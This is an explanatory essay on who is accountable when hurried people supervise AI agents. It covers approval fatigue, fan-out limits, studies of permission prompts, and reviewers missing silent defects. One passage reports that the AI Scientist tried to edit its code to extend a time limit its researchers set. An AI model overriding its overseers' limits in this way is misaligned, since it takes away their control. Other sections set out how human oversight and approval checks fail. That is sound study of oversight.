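# Who Is Accountable When Hurried Humans Supervise AI Agents

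## AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to turn a goal into a plan, then carries out the plan with tools such as calendars, email, code or databases. It can buy a train ticket, for example, while a chatbot can only list the trains. Organisations now give agents ordinary office work, such as arranging appointments, changing software, replying to customers and paying invoices, but a person usually remains answerable for the result. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching, approving or correcting an agent's work. This is often the agent's user, who has to fit supervision in between other duties. When the work goes wrong, the person who approved it may have had little chance to prevent the error, and it may be hard to identify who could have prevented it.

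### From a goal to a result

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A program that keeps a group of servers running may act for months without human help, but its developer decided beforehand what it would do when a server failed. An agent generates its course of action after someone has stated the goal, using its memory, its observations and the tools available to it. That course of action does not exist before deployment, so testers can examine only the system that will generate it.

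An AI agent works in a loop. The user states a goal in plain language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into steps. Software around the model then carries out a step, such as opening a file or sending a message. The result goes back to the model, which keeps or revises the plan, and this repeats until the agent delivers something. The recorded sequence of messages, actions and observations is called the trace.

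Someone who hands over a task in this way also hands over judgement. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes delegated action (performing a task) from delegated discretion (choosing how to perform it). A user who asks an agent to keep installation visits in line with deliveries leaves it to work out which emails contain news of a delivery, how to interpret them, and which appointments may move. Users have good reason to leave these choices open, since spelling them out could take as long as doing the job.

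Foster distinguishes an agent's capability from its authority. An agent that can send email or delete a database does not have authority to do so in pursuit of every goal. Ordinary computer permissions govern individual operations and cannot represent the purpose behind them. For example, an agent that can edit a calendar can usually move any appointment in it, including ones the user never had in mind.

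Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan, or when the system turns the plan into actions. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research from the first idea to the written paper. During testing, some experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. It was still working towards the result its users wanted, but in a way they had ruled out. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but they doubt that the gap will close. They also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one because its supervisor grows complacent.

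### A misread date

In this invented example, a coordinator at a kitchen-fitting company supervises six agents, which handle scheduling, staffing, transport, customer messages, purchasing and invoices. The calendar shows an oven installation on 4 March, and a British supplier emails to confirm that the oven will arrive on "04/03". The scheduling agent reads the date in the American order, as 3 April, and proposes moving the installation to match. The coordinator is on the phone when she sees an approval prompt (a request for permission before an agent acts) that reads "Apply calendar updates?" She approves it within seconds, as she has approved dozens like it that week.

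The other agents take their dates from the calendar. The staffing agent releases the technician to another job, the transport agent cancels the van, and the messaging agent emails the customer an apology with the new date. No warning appears, since 3 April is a valid date and every booking now agrees with the calendar. On 4 March the oven arrives at the restaurant, but nobody is there to install it, and no technician is free for another three weeks.

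In this case, the goal and the plan were sensible, but the agent passed one wrong value to a tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, explains that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch such a detailed error, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both people, as well as someone who only sets the goal and someone who only inspects the finished work, although each has different information and a different workload.

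### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices by when they happen. The first, steering, happens before the agent runs. The user configures what the agent may touch, how much it may spend and which actions need approval, and guides it with context or a revised plan. The kitchen company could have told its scheduling agent that British suppliers write the day before the month, but only if someone had anticipated the problem. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers argued over how much to specify. A sparse prompt left the agent to supply its own method, while a full one risked doing the scientifically interesting part for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run.

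Monitoring means following the trace, approving intermediate results or stopping the run while the agent works. This can be quick if the supervisor knows where to look. One researcher in the laboratory, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and the supervisor can see this at a glance without reading a long log. But Ryo also described an error that shifts every label by one video frame, and the plot can look normal when that happens.

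Auditing means reconstructing the work afterwards from the output and the trace. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and a user who wanted to check how they reached their one-line answer would have had to read a log of 7,230 words. Auditing the coordinator's calendar would be much easier, provided that someone suspected the date was wrong, but by then the technician would be on another job.

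In research on older forms of automation, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a supervisor who plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this scheme to AI agents and find that monitoring is the weak point. Human attention drifts over long periods, and a supervisor who reviews every action loses the benefit of delegating. They conclude that most useful supervision has to happen before and after the agent runs.

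They also describe a harm that checking each action would miss, even if someone had time to do it. A "secretary agent" handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. It declines meetings for decent reasons, such as a full slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice, although the head of the group regards mentoring them as a central duty. Nobody reviewing a single refusal would have had grounds to object. The case is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds for any standard that applies to a pattern of decisions, such as fairness between customers.

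### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh argue that four conditions must hold for any of these practices to work. The supervisor needs adequate knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and sufficient observation of its actions, including the intermediate ones. The supervisor also needs meaningful control over the agent's behaviour and must be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions. The coordinator was formally able to intervene, since she could have refused the calendar update. But she had no reason to refuse it, because she did not know how the agent read ambiguous dates and the prompt showed her neither the new date nor the supplier's email.

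In the products that Passi and Singh observed, builders, meaning the companies that make the models or the agent products, commonly supplied ways to intervene and some control but gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One explanation is that a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their published cases come from one laboratory, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But intervention by its nature depends on knowledge, whatever the size of the sample.

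The supervisor's double role makes the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while also trying to get a job done. Frequent prompts then produce approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve.

### Full control and ambient oversight

Rules and product announcements tend to describe a supervisor who understands what the agent is doing, decides which consequential actions it takes and has time to stop them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the system asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it.

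The European Union's AI Act describes the same kind of supervisor in more detail. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output correctly, override or reverse it, and halt the system safely. These people should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could perhaps include it. An agent that books oven installations would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk category, so the articles are relevant here mainly for their assumptions about what a supervisor can do.

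A person who asks one agent to draft one letter, and reads the letter before sending it, has full control. Such control becomes rarer as agents become faster and more numerous. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the practical obstacles: agents may act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents, and an emergency stop may come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Close supervision also takes away much of the autonomy that made the agent useful. Foster observes that a person with many agents has to ration attention among them, and that a continuously running agent may make its consequential choice when no one is watching.

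The oversight that remains in such cases can be called ambient oversight, a general watchfulness over agents' work that is not tied to any particular decision, so no one can say who checked what. The coordinator practises it when she keeps six windows open and skims the updates. This has some value, because she would probably notice if an agent emailed every customer at once. But it is no evidence that she checked the date of the oven installation, even though the company's log shows her name, a time and the word "approved".

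*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight". Control consists of operational measures that act before or during the work to prevent failures. Oversight works at the level of policy or after the event, and often serves to detect and correct failures. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering some form of control. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may add only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. The coordinator's approval resembled control because it came before the change took effect, but it could not function as control because nothing on her screen would have let her tell a right date from a wrong one.

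### Who might answer for the missed visit

Asking who is "responsible" for the missed installation combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Anyone or anything that helped cause an outcome is causally responsible for it. Someone is morally responsible, in the sense most relevant here, if they deserve blame or praise for the outcome. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty.

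A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. *What's my role?* (Porter et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, argues that causal responsibility is generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient for it, and that it need not bring legal responsibility. The coordinator was a cause of the missed visit, because the calendar would not have changed without her approval. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done. Her manager can demand an explanation before anyone has thought about blame, and the company may owe the customer money even if every employee behaved reasonably. The scheduling agent was also a cause, but the paper argues that AI systems can bear neither moral nor legal responsibility, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do and no legal system treats them as persons.

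Five parties might be accountable. The coordinator approved the calendar change. Her manager gave her six agents to supervise while she was also answering the phone. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its permissions, workload and supervision. It let a calendar change trigger staffing, transport and email actions with no further check. The agent builder designed a prompt that left out the dates. The model builder trained a language model that chose one reading of an ambiguous date without flagging the ambiguity.

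The AI Act divides these roles in roughly the same way. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, which may come from another company. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Someone who has an agent plan a family holiday is therefore a supervisor as the term is used here, but not a deployer under the Act.

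Porter and colleagues add a test for the duties that come with a role. A duty should be clear, achievable with the person's abilities and available support, and compatible with their other duties. Their example of an unrealistic duty is expecting a human to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly. Checking every calendar change from six agents during a phone call seems almost as unrealistic. If the company still makes the coordinator answer for the date, this creates an accountability gap, a mismatch between who could have prevented a failure and who answers for it. She would then be what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. An accountability gap can also leave nobody answerable, as when the manager blames the software, the agent builder blames the model, and the model builder says users should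 check dates. This institutional failure differs from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody fairly deserves it.

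## How much supervision one person's time allows

The kitchen company's coordinator supervises six agents because her manager gave her six. Whether that is too many depends on how long each agent can work alone and how long she needs to check its work. Robotics researchers worked out how these quantities are related for operators who control several robots or drones at once, and the same arithmetic applies to an office worker supervising several agents.

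### The fan-out estimate

In robotics, "fan-out" means the number of machines that one person can operate effectively. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of drone operators, start from this estimate:

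N = NT/IT + 1

While one agent works alone for NT minutes, the supervisor has time to attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first agent gives the total.

Suppose each of the coordinator's agents works for 15 minutes and then needs four minutes of her attention, in which she reads its proposal, opens the email behind it and compares the dates. She can supervise 15/4 + 1 = 4.75 agents, so six are too many. To keep all six working, she has to review the other five during each agent's 15 minutes of work, which leaves three minutes per review. With ten agents, she would have 1.7 minutes.

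She could instead take the full four minutes every time and let the agents wait. A round of six agents would then last 24 minutes, and each agent would spend five of them waiting for her. A round of ten would last 40 minutes, with 21 minutes of waiting. In both cases an average of 3.75 agents would be working at any moment. The four extra agents would increase output only if she shortened her reviews, so the manager who decides how many agents she has also decides how carefully she can check them.

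These figures assume that the coordinator does nothing else. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate the share of a person's time that one robot takes up as IT/(NT + IT), which here is 4/19, or 21%. She can manage 2.4 agents if she spends half her working day supervising, and 1.2 if she spends a quarter of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If she supervises full-time but is busy for no more than 70% of that time, her limit falls from 4.75 agents to 3.3.

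### Why the real limit is lower

Neglect time is hard to measure when a machine can fail while appearing to work. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is closing in on its target quickly but heading into a dead end. The scheduling agent was in a similar position after it misread "04/03". It had made a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning, failed test or visible fault, so anyone judging by its activity would have seen no reason to step in. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish the time a robot can actually work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. Their own model predicts a larger shortfall the more the operator misjudges the robot.

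Interaction time depends partly on how much there is to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, found that an average instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that takes ten minutes at 238 words a minute, the average adult speed that *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses in its research on developers with several agents. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that the agent's median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds. The samples differ, and one figure is a mean while the other is a median, but an NT of 45 seconds and an IT of ten minutes give a fan-out of 1.1. If these figures are roughly right, a person who runs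 three or four agents is skipping most of what the agents write.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The basic formula also takes for granted that the supervisor responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell correct this by adding waiting time (WT):

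N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. If an error triggers no alert, she may not notice it until a customer complains. If each intervention comes two minutes late on average, the coordinator's limit falls from 4.75 agents to 3.5. In a simulation of identical drones, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, losing track cut predicted capacity by 36%.

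Those drones did the same job independently. The coordinator's agents do six different jobs, so she has to recall where each one stood before she can judge its next request. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator with more robots has more to remember, which makes each interaction more demanding. IT therefore rises with N, but the formula holds it constant.

Requests arrive at uneven intervals. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers one question, the other agent waits. In the paper's model, the person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period, but agents can search old records instead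 of asking.

Wang and colleagues also ran the model with real AI agents on purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When searching was expensive, making the person available in only a quarter of the periods, instead of all of them, tripled the average cost of finishing four tasks from 13.4 to 40.3, even under their best rule for deciding which agent should ask. Most of that cost was delay. The rule saved about 11% compared with one that ignored the other agents' needs, so the person's availability mattered much more than the order of the questions. The model overstates the supervisor's reliability, because it assumes that every answer is correct, however many she has already given.

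### Approval fatigue

A supervisor who has three minutes for a review may not use them. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. She would have to read for about five and a half hours to find one dangerous request. For the other 999, clicking "approve" without reading would have led to the same result. After enough harmless requests, people click without reading, especially if they have other work to do.

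*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more work than people can review. It attributes the loss of scrutiny partly to fatigue from repeated requests and partly to automation bias. Supervisors may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. None of this is visible while the agents behave well, because approving a safe action by reflex leaves the same record as approving it after careful review.

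Many deployed agents depend on a person's attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Frequent stops limit how far an agent can go wrong unattended, but they give its supervisor more to approve.

### When more review makes things less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when a person reviews an AI agent's risky actions and each review tires that person. An automated guard gives every proposed action a risk score, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to the reviewer. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability levels off at 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent,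 many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed a person's approval or should not go ahead at all.

When the guard sent all 125 actions to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Sending fewer than that let more dangerous actions through, because the guard allowed too many of them itself. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 50 actions, the best share to send rose to 72%. At that share, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% under full review.

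Full review does worse because routine actions tire the reviewer. In a related simulation, one malicious action comes after 50 routine ones. If the guard forwards 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time, but if it forwards 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it.

The benefit depends on a guard that can recognise routine actions. If the guard chose at random which actions to send for review, it would do best to send them all, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one in five dangerous actions and those that skip review are never caught. Which actions count as dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, and it labelled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one.

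Turan stresses that these results come from a model, not a study of people. They follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas real reviewers make mistakes from the beginning and can take breaks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any actual workplace. The direction of the effect is still plausible wherever attention declines as requests accumulate and something can reliably filter out the harmless ones.

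### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

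Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the misses, since roughly five out of six testers approved the command even near the start. Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes looks very optimistic.

Each tester saw one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

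The test setting could have raised or lowered the detection rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. The article announces that an automated check will replace most approval prompts by default and reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Fewer prompts also let the company's agent run longer. With more than a thousand testers, the low detection rate cannot be due to chance, but the exact figure may not hold for people whose own code is at risk.

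In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse some things. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or they may want a different plan.

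Many users have stopped some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Someone who turns off approval prompts may still be supervising. In the earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But these experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in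 when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be using their attention better, even though they approve far fewer actions.

The figures support this only up to a point. Of the interruptions for which people gave a reason, 32% were to supply missing context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they are correcting the agent in about 3% of turns. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Complex tasks also had less oversight. Among agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in simple ones.

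In Anthropic's June 2026 analysis, which covers October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, and a novice's set off five. Novices' sessions had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise.

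Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not necessarily of programming. An accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation has to check counts as an expert even if she has never written code. This suggests that a supervisor who understands the work can safely hand over more of it at a time. But a language model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. A session can also pass its tests and still contain an error they missed.

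### Several agents at once

To step in at the right moment, a person has to be watching, and five agents are harder to watch than one. Most users still run one at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, measured the most agents each user had working at once during a week in June 2026. About 67% of users in organisations and 64% of individual users never had two working at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one, and 28.6% had five or more working at once. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working round the clock or nine working an eight-hour shift.

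Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. They tended to start another agent while they waited for the first, and all 14 said that keeping track of the sessions took effort. One developer concentrated on a second window and forgot what they had asked for in the first. Participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed the quickest response. Some returned to a session and found that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

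The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers completed one set of coding tasks with it and another without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. Their sense of control and their sense of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly, though with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement. It also did not require anyone to review the code, so the gain in speed does not account for the time a review would have taken.

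Evidence about what employers expect is mostly anecdotal. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises on the future of work, says in a 2026 Irish Times column that he has heard people argue that engineers should use ten agents at once. He has learnt to run no more than two or three himself.

An employer's encouragement can change working habits quickly, even without a formal target. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran training sessions and collected regular feedback to get staff to use Codex throughout their work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* found that in departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text staff generated with AI rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. The tools were improving at the same time, so the campaign may not account for the whole increase.

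Employers can also relieve an overloaded supervisor by sending them fewer cases. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose AI customer-service agents follow rules about when to involve staff. The company can adjust those rules when it is short of staff. Whether a customer's problem reaches a person may then depend on how many people are working that day, and staff can't catch mistakes in cases that aren't sent to them.

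## What reviewers miss in finished work

When a case does reach a person, the agent may already have finished the job. If a program crashes or a payment bounces, the reviewer knows that something is wrong and usually has some idea where to look. If the error is silent, she has to suspect a problem without any warning, work out what it might be, find evidence that would expose it, and read that evidence correctly.

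Suppose the kitchen company's coordinator had spent a quiet afternoon reviewing the new schedule. She could have confirmed that the technician's bookings, the van and the customer's email all matched the calendar. Only the supplier's original email would have exposed the mistake, and she would have had to think to open it.

Passi and Singh describe a subtler case from their fieldwork in a laboratory. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent returned a tidy file with figures in the range the team had set as correct. The researchers discovered only when they went back over its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically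 wrong". If the agent had used a faster fly, the figure would have been wrong and the file would have looked just as tidy.

Merely having an answer available may discourage doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer questions. Those with access to AI advice almost stopped doing so, although the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions than participants without AI advice and were correct less often.

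### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find silent errors in work an agent has just finished. The 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as adding up a customer's charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two and visibly broken in two.

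Participants could hand in each task only after the code passed a set of automated checks. The silently defective code passed, while the visibly broken code failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

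Reviewers readily spotted the visible failures, but they resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome. The rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed.

Reviewers were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, so asking them whether they were sure would have told a manager very little. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect in place. Their average rating on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they had seen their first results.

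Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have worked slightly better. Sixteen of them resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than people who gave low ones.

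### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect. Most people who missed a defect had tried to find one. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

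| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In two-thirds of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific risk. In many general checks, participants reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Such tests can be useful only if the reviewer knows what they cover. A participant who found a defect explained that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and lowercase letters alike, so they tested that themselves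 and the code failed.

Careful review was hard to see from outside. Participants typed and moved the cursor at about the same rate whether or not the code had a silent defect. When they resolved a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing on average, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they failed. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An organisation would therefore struggle to prove from its activity logs that someone had reviewed an agent's work properly. The logs might show several tests and a follow-up question to the agent, all of them irrelevant to the error.

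### How firm the comparisons are

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants resolved the defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 resolved the defect in the code that merged class times. That code treated a class ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten as a single class. The rates for the other four tasks fell in between.

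The improvement between rounds is better supported, because the researchers varied which tasks came first and the difference remained after they allowed for task difficulty. In the second round, participants were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but they recognised more of the defects. They had just learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one said this had made them suspect a trap. Few office workers are told after every third task which mistakes they missed, so the second-round figure is probably less typical of ordinary work.

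Tasks in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. This does not prove that five more minutes would have led to success in the others, since fixing a defect and testing the repair also take time. Extra time is also of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what to test. Of the two extreme tasks, participants spent longer on the class times, where almost everyone failed, than on the billing task, averaging 8.7 and 6.1 minutes respectively.

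The weakest comparison concerns the effect of a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. A failure may briefly make people more alert until a success reassures them, but the second group had only six people, and resolving one more defect would have doubled their rate. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (38.9%), so the contrast comes more from six people doing unusually badly than from a clear benefit to the others. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

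### Reviewing under pressure

*Looks Fine to Me* did not vary how much time people had. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they were "more mindless" when rushing, but that is only a recollection. Other researchers have imposed time limits, mostly on single judgements that take seconds or a minute. Those judgements are simpler than reviewing an agent's finished work.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens, some against on-screen timers. When the AI's recommendation appeared before people had made their own choice, they agreed with 41% of its wrong recommendations without time pressure and 59% with it. Time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. The AI still largely protected hurried people's average accuracy,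 which fell from 77% to 74%, while the accuracy of people working without AI fell from 66% to 51%.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. After people had worked with a timer, they kept their quicker habits in the blocks without one. Some of this may be due to practice at the puzzles. But if the habit carries over to office work, a supervisor who rushes through a busy morning may check no more carefully in a quiet afternoon.

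The effect on errors is less clear in other tasks. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They switched their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones, but time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's errors. When the system was wrong, though, their accuracy fell by 44% under the greatest pressure and 31% under the least. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

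The same experiment gives reason to doubt that reviewers improve decisions, whether or not they are hurried. Seeing the system's verdict raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system would have scored 92.3% alone. People overruled many of its correct verdicts and often accepted its mistakes. In an arrangement like this one, a human check makes the final decision less accurate on average, even though the human is accountable for it.

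Time pressure may also make errors larger without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. In about 7% of the AI-assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but these wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. Each average comes from 19 judgements, and some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI.

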